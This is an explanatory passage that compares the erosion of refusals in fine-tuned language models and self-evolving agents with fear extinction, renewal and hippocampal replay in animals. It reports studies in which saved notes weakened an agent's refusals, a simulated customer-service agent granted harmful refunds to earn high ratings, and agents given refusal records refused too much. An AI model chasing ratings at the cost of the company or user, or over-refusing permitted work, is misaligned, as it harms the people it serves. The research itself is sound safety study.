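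Notes that an agent saves from earlier tasks can weaken its refusals without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down useful strategies. When given those notes, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Catastrophic forgetting can't explain the drop, because the weights hadn't changed. The notes presumably encouraged the agent to carry out the task. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) supports this interpretation, as it identifies records of carrying out tasks as a main driver of unsafe behaviour. Adding records of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents then refused too much.

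When an agent takes a risky action and sees what follows, the outcome can disconfirm what it learned about the danger. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds, testing it every ten. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

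This is closer to what happens to an animal that meets the cue without the shock, but there are two differences. The agent received a reward instead of merely escaping punishment, so the episode resembles counterconditioning more than extinction. The danger also remained, because the refund still cost the company money, which the customer's rating didn't reflect. A rat in extinction, by contrast, correctly learns that the shocks have stopped. Quick feedback can teach an agent that an action is safe before any harm becomes visible. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for such errors, gives the example of an agent that records caffeine as a headache remedy because a user reports immediate relief.

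The refund episode is a single simulated history with ten test questions at each check. In a larger experiment, Shao and colleagues used 40 cases in which they wrote the agent's past experiences themselves. In more than 60% of these cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the company. They chose no such actions when they had no memories. The experiment shows that misleading experience can produce unsafe choices, but it did not measure how often agents would gather such experience on their own.

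### How far the results extend to larger models

Most of the fine-tuning experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which are far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Some evidence comes from larger models. Shao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B became less safe after training on planning tasks that an agent had generated. Their result with a 480-billion-weight model concerns saved notes, so it doesn't show how well a model that size would retain refusal when its weights are changed. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, when it was a leading commercial model.

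Later training probably weakens safety behaviour in larger models too, but the size of the effect varies widely even among small ones. Training on the conversation summaries raised harmful compliance to 23.4% in Llama-2-7B-Chat but left Gemma-1.1-7B at 2.0%, almost where it started. Across Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's six task orders, Gemma-2-9B's rate rose only from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and so might notice a harmful request after the first few tokens. The figures also come from training without safeguards. Developers can mix safety examples into later training, which kept harmful compliance from rising in the same study.

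## Whether fine-tuning hides or erases earlier behaviour

A language model that stops refusing harmful requests after later training may have lost what it learned, or it may still hold the learning in its weights but no longer use it. Psychologists face the same question about extinguished fear, and they check whether the fear returns. Researchers can test a neural network in the same way, and they can also examine its internal representations, the numbers that each layer computes from the input and passes to the next. In most experiments so far, fine-tuning hides a behaviour quickly and erases it much later, if at all.

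### Deleting rules from an invented language

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on an invented language so that they would know exactly what it had learned, as described in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. Each of four rounds replaces every symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, which produces the 16 tokens the network sees. Each symbol has six possible pairs, chosen at random, which work like synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from a sentence to the symbols behind it.

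Once the network could predict these sentences well, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and continued training on sentences that used only the other three. This training introduced no new rules.

They measured the network's output by having it write sentences and counting how often it used a deleted pair. The share started at a half and soon fell almost to zero. They measured its representations by replacing one pair in a sentence with a deleted synonym and comparing what the network computed for the two versions. The representations stayed nearly identical long after the network had stopped producing deleted pairs, and diverged only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the network could also still use deleted pairs early in a sentence to predict the rest, much as people understand some words they never use.

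Deleted pairs disappeared from the output first at the lowest level of the grammar. The time they took to disappear grew with the level ℓ roughly as 3^(ℓ/2), where 3 is the number of pairs kept, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues suggest that a token depends most strongly on the rule directly above it, so a deletion there produces the largest errors for training to correct. Their mathematical argument strictly covers only the lowest level.

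### Why outputs change before representations

Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common training method that scales each update so that every weight moves by about the learning rate η, however large or small the gradient is. If the data keep pushing a weight in the same direction, it travels a distance of about ηt in *t* steps. If the pushes vary at random from batch to batch, most of them cancel out, and the weight drifts only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance *D* is therefore

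t ≈ D/η for a steady push, and t ≈ (D/η)² for random drift.

Lowering the learning rate slows forgetting from random drift far more than forgetting from a steady push. Suppose a weight has to move 0.01 to change some behaviour. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a steady push moves it that far in 100 steps and random drift in about 10,000. If the learning rate is ten times lower, the steady push needs 1,000 steps and the drift about a million.

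Training on data without the deleted pairs steadily reduces the network's tendency to produce them. Luo and colleagues proposed that this data doesn't push the network's representations of those pairs in either direction, so only drift would damage them. They tested this by training at three learning rates (η). The time for deleted pairs to disappear from the output was proportional to 1/η, and the time for their representations to degrade was proportional to 1/η², as the two formulas predict.

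In another test, they changed the training so that it stopped lowering a token's probability once that probability was very low. Use of the deleted pairs then levelled off just above zero, but the representations degraded on the same schedule as before. The continuing pressure against the deleted pairs evidently did not cause this degradation.

The fast change is fairly close to extinction, because the network keeps receiving contexts that a deleted pair used to follow half the time and now never follows. The slow change is interference, because random drift carries no information about the deleted pairs.

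Luo and colleagues also altered the slow change without affecting the fast one. At each step, they added a pull that moved every weight a tiny fraction of the way back to its original value. The network still stopped producing deleted pairs just as quickly, but when the pull was strong enough, it kept its representations of them throughout the run. Strong weight decay, a common setting that pulls the weights toward zero, made the representations degrade sooner.

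### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues tested how much the surviving representations helped relearning by stopping the fine-tuning at various points and training the network on the full grammar again. When they stopped after the output had changed but before the representations had, the network relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. The advantage was greatest at the top level.

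At the lowest level, relearning was slower than learning from scratch no matter when fine-tuning stopped. A new network learns those rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned one first has to undo its strong tendency to avoid them. After the representations had degraded, relearning was still faster than learning from scratch only at the top level. Relearning had also gradually slowed while the representations were intact, so good representations don't guarantee fast relearning. These relearning times come from a single network.

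The researchers then tried real languages. They trained a network with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before 100 steps. To check whether the network could still make sense of French, the researchers compared its representations of French sentences with its representations of the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of representations became much more alike only after about 100 steps.

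The network recovered its French almost at once if retraining on both languages began by step 100, but took nearly as long as a network trained only on English if retraining began at step 1,000. A repeat with Turkish gave similar results for output and representations. But French remained easy to recover for only about the first 100 of 100,000 steps, a much shorter period than the grammar experiment might suggest. Luo and colleagues found the same separation only in some cases in two larger models trained to write code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights.

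### Earlier evidence of hidden abilities

Before these experiments, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had proposed in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning often leaves an existing ability in place and adds a thin "wrapper" around it. They took a network that had learned to count the letter *a* in a string and fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. The fine-tuning strings always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one. It seemed to take this shortcut, and when they removed between 5 and 15 neurons, it went back to counting *a*s correctly.

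That task was designed to make a wrapper possible, so it is weak evidence of how common wrappers are. Jain and colleagues also trained small models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. The most effective of their three methods reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same as in a control model whose original training had included none. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate used earlier, compared with 31% in the control. After 300 steps it was 81% or 69%, compared with 44%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories, but the fine-tuned models wrote twists more often than the control at both points.

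*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech recognition, found a weaker but better controlled effect. The researchers modelled their experiment on international adoptees. Some people adopted from Korea as children cannot speak or understand Korean as adults, yet they relearn its sounds faster than people who never heard it. The researchers trained a network to transcribe German and then switched it abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates, it was about as accurate on German as if it had been given the wrong audio.

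When the network later trained on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a network that had learned only French. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than one that had learned English and then French, so most of the benefit came from the earlier German, not from learning another language first. The traces of German were concentrated in the lowest four of the 12 layers that process the sound. Replacing those layers with layers from the French-only network reduced the advantage more than replacing any other layers.

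A saving of 14% is modest. In the Rescorla-Wagner example from the section on returning fear, a rat with only a tenth of its original association left needed seven pairings instead of eight, a saving of about the same size. Plantinga and colleagues have shown that some of their network's German survived, but the language was not intact and could not simply be switched back on.

### Rapid reacquisition

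Fast relearning in networks corresponds closely to rapid reacquisition in animals, since both tests repeat the original training and measure how long it takes. The best evidence that old knowledge can survive almost intact comes from Zheng, Cai and colleagues' *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They trained a model on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps and recovered only to about 20% by the end of this training.

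Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got 96% right. Nobody could work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so the model must have kept the facts throughout and lost only the tendency to use them to answer that kind of question. They call this spurious forgetting. However, they used a very low learning rate, and representations last longest at low learning rates according to Luo and colleagues' rule.

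They also tried this with refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in their test until further training removed its refusals completely. They then fine-tuned it on ten harmful requests, each paired with a refusal the original model had written. After ten passes through these examples, it again refused about 99% of the requests in the test.

This resembles rapid reacquisition, but the model could have reached 99% without retaining anything from its original training. Suppose a network's estimates for two dangers are *r* + *a* and *r* + *b*, where *r* is a weight that both share. Original training sets *r* to −6 and both *a* and *b* to −2, so both estimates are −8. Later training on other things raises *r* to 0, and both estimates rise to −2. If the network then relearns the first danger alone, gradient descent lowers *r* and *a* by 3 each. This returns the first estimate to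 −8 and lowers the second to −5, halfway back to its original value, even though the network wasn't retrained on the second danger.

*Free-Lunch Learning* proves that in networks that spread each association over many weights, relearning some associations tends to restore others, and that this becomes more likely as the number of weights grows. This effect, also called free-lunch learning, is probably the closest that networks come to reinstatement, in which a few shocks bring back an animal's fear of a tone. The match is loose because the network gets complete new examples, not just the bad outcome.

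But in the example with two dangers, the second estimate would have fallen by 3 even if the network had never learned about that danger before, so the fall is due to generalisation rather than memory. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* separates the two, and reports that networks with a hidden layer can show recovery without any generalisation. The amount of recovery depended on how far relearning moved the weights back towards their original values.

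An experimenter could test how much of the restored refusal was memory by giving the same ten examples to a model that had never learned to refuse. Such a model might do well too. As the previous section described, a version of Llama-2 with no safety training almost never complied with harmful requests when it was made to begin its answers with an apology. The 99% figure also doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

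### Renewal

Extinguished fear returns when an animal leaves the place where extinction happened. For a language model, the closest equivalent to a place is the prompt template, the fixed text a developer puts around every request. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems using different templates, then tested each version on 400 harmful requests, again using different templates. A plain template marked only where the user's request began and ended, a second added the standard wording of the Alpaca collection, and a third added instructions to be helpful and safe. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew an answer with the highest harmfulness score.

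| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with plain template | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Plain | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca wording | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| Safety instructions | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

In every column, the model fine-tuned with the template used in the test has the highest rate of harmful responses. Changing the template after fine-tuning did not always help, since the model fine-tuned with the plain template was more harmful with the Alpaca wording than with its own template. But when the safety instructions appeared only in the test, the rate was about 1%, so the model was again refusing nearly all harmful requests. The instructions alone cannot explain this, because the rate was 18.08% when they appeared in both fine-tuning and the test.

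This matches renewal well in one respect, because the lost behaviour returned in a different context without retraining. It differs in how the behaviour was lost, because the mathematics training interfered with refusal rather than extinguishing it. The loss also spread to formats never used in training, whereas Charles and colleagues' rats showed no general loss of fear in the extinction chamber.

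Other lost abilities have come back in a similar way. Luo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan, who changed the prompt and recovered abilities that fine-tuning had apparently removed. They propose that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data, so a prompt unlike those data escapes the bias. This resembles the latent-cause theory of extinction, in which a rat decides whether it is in the dangerous situation or the safe one before it responds. But a network trained by gradient descent does not explicitly calculate the odds of each situation, and its training does not reserve separate weights for each one.

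An experiment with the invented language produced nothing like renewal. Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned network the first half of a sentence, written partly with deleted pairs, and let it write the rest. The network hardly ever used a deleted pair in its half. This may be because the original grammar chose every pair independently, so a deleted pair in the first half had never been a sign that others would follow, and the network had no reason to treat it as a change of context. In real text, by contrast, a French sentence usually means that more French will follow.

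### Spontaneous recovery

An extinguished fear can return simply because two weeks have passed. Time alone cannot change the behaviour of a network whose weights are not being trained, because its output probabilities depend only on its weights and its input. A model that receives the date in its prompt could in principle respond differently later, but it would be responding to a changed input, which is closer to renewal. Bouton would also class spontaneous recovery in animals as a form of renewal, since he treats time as part of the context.

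Even a network designed to imitate animal conditioning can lack spontaneous recovery. *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) simulates brain cells that learn to associate a cue with an outcome and lose the response when the outcome stops. The cells relearn the association faster at first than they learn to predict a different outcome, because a little of the old response remains. But the old response never returns on its own, because extinction in this network weakens the original association instead of adding a second one. So fast relearning doesn't prove that a memory is intact enough to return by itself.

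Networks sometimes recover old learning while training on something else. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, showed that if a network recalls a set of associations imperfectly, training it on a new, unrelated set usually improves its recall of the old one. They attribute this to the geometry of high-dimensional weight spaces. The result doesn't contradict catastrophic forgetting, because a network that recalls everything perfectly has no room to improve.

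Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found a more surprising recovery. They trained a language model with a billion weights on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten steps on each, and went through the sequence five times. On the second pass, the model's error on the first article rose as expected while it trained on the others. But the error peaked at around the 60th article and then fell. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had undone more than half of its forgetting. This recovery was stronger in larger models and did not occur when the order of the articles was shuffled.

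Yang and colleagues found early evidence for a simple explanation of the model's apparent anticipation. Articles that are neighbours in the sequence come to have similar representations, so training on one also improves performance on those next to it. The benefit was nearly as large for the preceding article as for the following one. A danger that has vanished from the training data has no fixed place in a repeating sequence, so this kind of recovery would not protect an agent from it.

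In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report the closest match to spontaneous recovery, since the recovery they found needs neither a repeating sequence nor any return of the old material. They taught a network facts about two groups of invented people, such as their home towns and employers. The first group's answers came from the first half of a list, and the second group's came from the second half. They then trained the network on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and later slowly declined again.

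The collapse came from a shift shared by all the old facts. Suppose that for a person from Boston, the network gives Boston a score of 5, other towns in the first half 2, and towns in the second half 1. Early training on the new people teaches the network to favour the second half in general, raising those towns by perhaps 6 points to 7. The network now answers wrongly, but Boston is still well ahead of the other towns in its own half. Subtracting the 6 points restores the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

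The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each representation to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, the part that distinguishes one person from another shrinks as the shared shift grows. This does no harm until the network starts to learn the new people individually. The shift then interferes with that learning, so training reverses it, which brings back the old facts as a side effect.

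A pretrained language model with a billion weights went through the same three stages when the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and home towns. It did not recover the old facts when the new ones were about real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. The model still stored most of the old facts, though, and they came back when the researchers removed a single direction of change from each of its weight matrices.

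Harmless fine-tuning may affect refusals much as it affected the product facts, because a general shift towards answering remains useful throughout training. This would fit the general loss of caution that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found in Llama-3-8B. If so, the model's refusals would not return on their own, however long training lasted, even though much of what produced them had survived. This is a guess, because Palit and colleagues studied only facts.

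### Lost refusals and suppressed abilities

If refusal corresponds to the rat's original fear, these results are fairly encouraging. A model that has stopped refusing can start again after a handful of examples, or even after a change of template. The evidence that refusal is quick to restore is better than the evidence that the original learning survives. Refusal may be like the lowest level of the invented grammar, which a new network learned so fast that having learned it before could not have saved any time. Whether the original learning survives may not matter much to a developer who notices the loss, because they can teach the behaviour again either way.

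If refusal corresponds to extinction, the same results are a reason for concern. A model usually needs far more training to acquire a dangerous ability than to learn to refuse to use it, so a surviving ability would save much more relearning than a surviving refusal. Luo and colleagues caution that suppressing an unwanted behaviour does not show that its underlying representations are gone. Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning a model for something else. On this view, the rise in harmful compliance after training on code or German summaries is a relapse, and low harmful compliance in a safety test shows only that the model is not using the ability under the test's conditions.

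Longer training would be a poor way to remove such a dangerous ability. Random drift erodes whatever the training data no longer exercise, including the representations that refusal depends on if the data contain no harmful requests. Pulling the weights towards their original values would help preserve the refusals, but it would also help preserve the dangerous ability.

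## How replay in the brain protects old memories

Animals keep learning throughout their lives without forgetting old lessons as abruptly as neural networks do. One influential explanation is that the brain replays past experiences, reactivating the patterns of neural activity that accompanied them, and so keeps learning from them. An animal that replayed an encounter with a danger could remember to avoid it without meeting it again. There is good evidence that replay helps new memories last, but much less evidence that it maintains a fear for months or years.

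### Learning one thing at a time

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the experiments that drew researchers' attention to catastrophic forgetting. Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes one of them, in which a network learned to add one to other numbers and then lost the ability to do so when it learned to add two.

Their other experiment copied a classic test of human memory. People first learned a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive" with "dishtowel", and then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive" with "banana". Once they knew the second list as well as they ever would, they could still recall more than half of the first. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it produced any correct answers on the second, as McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) recount in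 *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*.

McClelland and colleagues then tested whether the order of training was the cause. They started with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, for example that a robin can grow, move and fly. They used one of two methods to teach it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. In focused training, the network saw only the penguin facts, while in interleaved training it saw them mixed with everything it had learned before. Both methods used the same learning rate.

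With focused training, the network learned about penguins much faster, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because a penguin can do everything that the network's fish can do. With interleaved training, it learned about penguins slowly, but its other answers hardly got worse. Whenever the weights moved too far, the old examples produced errors, and training on them corrected the damage.

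### A fast memory and a slow one

An animal can't always learn slowly. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole and must immediately learn to avoid the place. If its brain forced that lesson into a network like the one above, the change might damage what the animal already knew about less threatening species.

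According to the theory of complementary learning systems, mammals solve this with two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores each experience quickly. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent memories to the neocortex. These repetitions are interspersed with other experiences, and the neocortex learns a little from each one. Replay runs about 20 times faster than the original events, so the hippocampus can repeat one event many times in a single sleep.

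The hippocampus can learn quickly because its memories overlap so little. In one of its regions, only about 1% of the cells are active for any one memory. Two unrelated memories therefore share on average about 1% of their active cells, and changing the connections for one barely affects the other. Memories in the cortex overlap more, which makes them more prone to interference but also allows the cortex to generalise. An animal relying on its hippocampus alone could remember a lion at a particular watering hole but would learn little about lions in general.

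### How fear becomes independent of the hippocampus

Some of the best evidence for this division of labour comes from a fear experiment that Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow published in 1992. They put rats in an unfamiliar chamber and gave them 15 pairings of a tone with a shock. They destroyed the hippocampus in separate groups 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later, and returned the rats to the chamber a week after surgery. Rats that had surgery after one day showed hardly any fear of the chamber, and fear increased with the interval before surgery.

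The rats with the oldest memories did best, so the memory cannot simply have faded with time. Something must have strengthened it outside the hippocampus during the interval. Stuart Zola-Morgan and Larry Squire found a similar but weaker pattern in monkeys that had learned which of two objects hid a reward.

Kim and Fanselow's rats also kept their fear of the tone, no matter how soon they had the surgery. A simple association between a tone and a shock evidently doesn't need the hippocampus, so hippocampal replay can't be the general explanation of why conditioned fear lasts. It could more plausibly explain why fear of places and situations lasts.

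McClelland and colleagues summarised the theory in two equations. The strength of the hippocampal memory, H, decays at a constant rate. The strength of the cortical memory, C, changes each day by

change in C = k · H · (1 − C) − d · C.

The first term is what the cortex learns from replay, which becomes rarer as H fades, and the second is what the cortex forgets. To fit the rats' results, McClelland and colleagues started H at 0.8 and C at 0.03, with H decaying at 5% a day, k = 0.04 and d = 0.011. On the first day, C gains 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.97, or 0.031, and loses almost nothing, so it doubles.

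With these values, C reaches 0.34 after 28 days and peaks at about 0.35 a week later. By then so little of H is left that the cortical memory fades faster than replay strengthens it, and C falls to about 0.17 four months after the shocks. This decline is an extrapolation, since the experiment ended after five weeks and the rats with an intact hippocampus showed no reliable loss of fear in that time. The rates also vary widely. For patients who tried to recall old television programmes after electroconvulsive therapy, the best fit had both the hippocampal and cortical memories fading by only about 0.1% a day. Whatever the rates, replay from a fading hippocampal memory can only postpone forgetting. A fear can last indefinitely only if something renews the hippocampal memory or the cortical memory hardly fades.

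### What protects the older memories

In the 1995 simulations, old knowledge survives because the network keeps encountering it. The network learns new facts about penguins while it continues to train on robins and salmon. In a simulation of Kim and Fanselow's experiment, 20 other associations recur every simulated day, and the hippocampus replays only the new one. This protects memories of things an animal still encounters in daily life, but not memories of a danger it successfully avoids.

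Kumaran and colleagues say it is an open question which memories the brain mixes with new ones. The hippocampus might replay all the recent experiences it still holds, or only those related to the new one. Or the cortex might generate typical examples from the knowledge it already stores. The first two processes could preserve the memory of an old danger only while the hippocampus still held a record of it. The third could preserve it for longer, provided the cortex still stored enough about the danger to generate an example.

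Evidence from people with hippocampal damage challenges the idea that old memories need continual replay. Surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain in a patient known as H.M. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of events, and he had lost those from the weeks and months before surgery, but his more distant memories seemed intact. If old memories depended on hippocampal replay, they should have deteriorated too. Slow learning in the cortex may have been enough to protect them, and H.M. was also acquiring much less new knowledge that could have interfered with them.

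Experiments that disrupt replay give more direct evidence of what it does, but they mostly concern new memories. Replay tends to occur during brief bursts of hippocampal activity called sharp-wave ripples. Kumaran and colleagues cite studies in which disrupting ripples in rodents impaired the transfer of memories to the cortex. In one study, mice learned to fear a place, and researchers then blocked the output of a hippocampal region. This reduced the ripples and weakened the lasting memory. The result is good evidence that replay, or something else that happens during ripples, helps establish a fear. To show that replay maintains fear, researchers would have to disrupt replay long after the memory had become independent of the hippocampus.

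### Extra weight for rare events

In their revision of the theory, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus marks surprising or emotionally important events and replays them more often, so that the cortex does not simply learn the statistics of the environment. If the hippocampus instead replayed experiences in proportion to how often they happened, it would have the same trouble with rare dangers as the replay buffers described earlier.

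They illustrate this with a child who knows that dogs are friendly and then meets an aggressive one. Suppose the child has met 999 friendly dogs. If the child's brain replays each of those encounters once and the frightening one 50 times, the aggressive dog accounts for 50 of 1,049 replays, or nearly 5%, compared with 0.1% if every encounter were replayed once. Ordinary encounters are then much less likely to erase what the child learned from the frightening one.

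But extra replay also distorts the evidence. If the cortex learned from each replay as though it were a new encounter, it would learn that one dog in 20 is aggressive. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that post-traumatic stress disorder may be an extreme case, in which runaway reactivation makes a single terrible experience dominate. A brain that protects rare lessons this way therefore needs to limit the number of repetitions or keep a record of how rare the event was.

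Some dangers need less repetition. Kumaran and colleagues describe rats that took several weeks to learn where in an arena to find food when given each of six flavours. The rats then learned two new flavour-place pairs from a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. Simulations suggest that a network can absorb new information quickly if it agrees with what the network has already learned. An animal that knows about cliffs could probably learn about another cliff this way. A friendly kind of animal that suddenly attacks would be more like the penguin, which contradicted what the network had learned about birds.

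### Rats that replay the path to a shock

Researchers can partly tell what a rat is replaying by recording its place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. If cells for neighbouring spots fire in rapid sequence while the rat stands still, it is presumably replaying a path.

In 2017, Wu, Haggerty, Kemere and Ji studied replay during avoidance in four rats. The rats first explored a track with a light half and a dark half, and strongly preferred the dark. They then received two mild shocks at the dark end. When they explored the track again, they consistently stopped before the shock zone and turned back. According to *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, during these pauses, just before the rats turned round, their place cells reliably fired in a sequence that represented a path into the shock zone.

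The rats were thus reactivating a memory of a place they no longer entered, as they would need to do for an avoidance memory to survive without new shocks. The review suggests that replay served to predict what would happen if they went on. But the timing doesn't show that the replay made them turn back. These were also the rats' next runs after the shocks, when the memory would still have been fresh even without replay to protect it.

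In a second experiment, four rats ran laps for food, could return along any of three arms, and learned to avoid the arm where the experimenters shocked them on the eyelid. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports that place cells that changed where they fired during this learning were especially likely to reactivate. This also suggests that the hippocampus gives some priority to what has just become dangerous, but again the evidence comes from animals that were still learning.

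### When replaying a danger is worthwhile

A theory that Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 predicts which memories a brain should replay. *Exploring replay* sets out the reasoning. Each replay updates the estimated value of one action in one place, much as a step of Q-learning does. The update is useful only if it changes what the animal will do there, and only if the animal will be there again. The theory therefore ranks replays by

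priority = need × gain.

Need is how often the animal expects to visit the place in the future, with sooner visits counting for more. Gain is how much better the animal will do on each visit because the replay has changed its choice.

Suppose a rat on the track can enter the dark end or turn back, and turning back is worth 0. The rat valued entering at 2 until it received a shock there worth −10. Replaying the shock lowers its estimate for entering to −10, so next time it will turn back and get 0 instead of −10, a gain of 10. If the rat expects to reach this point three times, the replay's priority is 10 × 3 = 30.

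If the rat replays the shock again, the gain is zero because the estimate is already −10. A rat that remembers the danger perfectly therefore has no reason to replay it, however severe the shock was. Replay becomes worthwhile only after some forgetting, and how much the rat must forget depends on how it makes decisions. The table compares a rat that always takes the action with the higher estimate with one that sometimes takes the other. The second rat enters with probability 1/(1 + e^(−q/2)), where q is its current estimate for entering. In each case, replay restores the estimate to −10.

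| Current estimate for entering | Gain if the rat always picks the better action | Chance that the second rat enters | Gain for the second rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| −8 | 0 | 1.8% | 0.1 |
| −4 | 0 | 12% | 1.1 |
| −1 | 0 | 38% | 3.7 |
| +1 | 10 | 62% | 6.2 |

The first rat gains nothing from replay until it has forgotten so much that it would walk into the shock. It then gets hurt on its next visit unless it replays the shock first, which restores the memory. The second rat has some reason to refresh the memory earlier, because every bit of forgetting makes a mistake more likely.

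Need can also fall to zero. Wu and colleagues' rats kept returning to the point where they had to choose, so the memory was still useful to them. A rat that stayed off the track altogether would not expect to return, so it would stop replaying the danger even as the memory faded. By this rule, an animal that avoids a danger more widely also rehearses it less.

The theory predicts that rats will replay the shock zone after a shock, and they did. It less easily explains why they kept replaying the zone once they were avoiding it, unless they learned only part of the lesson from each replay or the memory was fading quickly. Mattar and Daw also did not explain how a brain could find the most useful replays without trying them first.

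*A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* offers a simpler explanation, in which the brain doesn't calculate gain. Its simulated rat replays places that it has experienced often, and the rats in the experiment had spent much of their time in the dark half before the shocks. In the simulation, replay enters the shock zone for this reason and helps the animal learn to avoid it. Both theories fit what the rats did, but they make different predictions about a danger that an animal has met only once, in a place it hardly knows. Under the simpler theory, the brain is unlikely to replay that danger, even if doing so would be very useful.

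### Replay when memories fade

Forgetting may explain why people sometimes replay their bad choices. In a 2020 experiment, Eran Eldar and colleagues had people move between images that were worth different numbers of points, and used magnetic recordings of brain activity to infer which images came to mind between moves. The people who planned best tended to replay moves that had turned out badly, and were then less likely to make those moves again.

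*Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* (Antonov, Gagne and colleagues, 2022) explained this by adding forgetting to Mattar and Daw's theory. The simulated learner needed replay only in the first few trials if it didn't forget, but with forgetting it had to keep replaying, and it mostly replayed bad moves. Ordinary experience refreshed the values of good moves because the learner kept making them. It seldom made the bad moves, so their values drifted up towards the average reward it was earning, which made them look better than they were.

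The same reasoning applies to a danger. Avoidance cuts off the experience that would correct the learner's estimate, so replay has to correct it instead. The learner in this model remembers the value of each move, which guides its choices, and separately keeps a map of where each move leads. However, replay relies on the map to repair the values, and it helped most when the values faded while the map stayed accurate.

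If the map fades too, the learner becomes unsure where a move leads and averages over the possible outcomes. For a bad move, this average can still be lower than the inflated value, so replay may still lower that value. That can be enough to choose well among moves that differ by a few points, but it would help much less with a catastrophe, because averaging it with ordinary outcomes hides how bad it is.

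Antonov and colleagues fitted the model to the participants' choices, and it predicted that 20 of them would replay moves often enough to measure. It estimated that replay raised these people's chance of making the best move by about 5% on average, but made two of them do worse because they had largely forgotten where the moves led. These estimates depend on the model's reconstruction of what people replayed, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changed the replay itself. The task also involved points rather than threats.

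Some replay may serve to preserve memories, whether or not those memories would change a decision. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After they learned the result, with no choice coming up, they replayed more of the paths they had visited less in the recent past.

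A brain that followed this second pattern would refresh its memory of a danger because the animal had stayed away from it, even while the gain was still zero. This is probably the most promising form of replay for retaining a lesson about a rare danger. But it requires the brain to spend time replaying many memories it will never use, since most paths that an animal has stopped taking are out of the way rather than dangerous.

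### Learning about danger without being hurt

An animal can also update its knowledge of danger through harmless experiences. Baczkowski, Haaker and Schwabe argue in *Inferring danger with minimal aversive experience* (2023) that people work out many dangers by combining a few bad experiences with what they have learned in safety.

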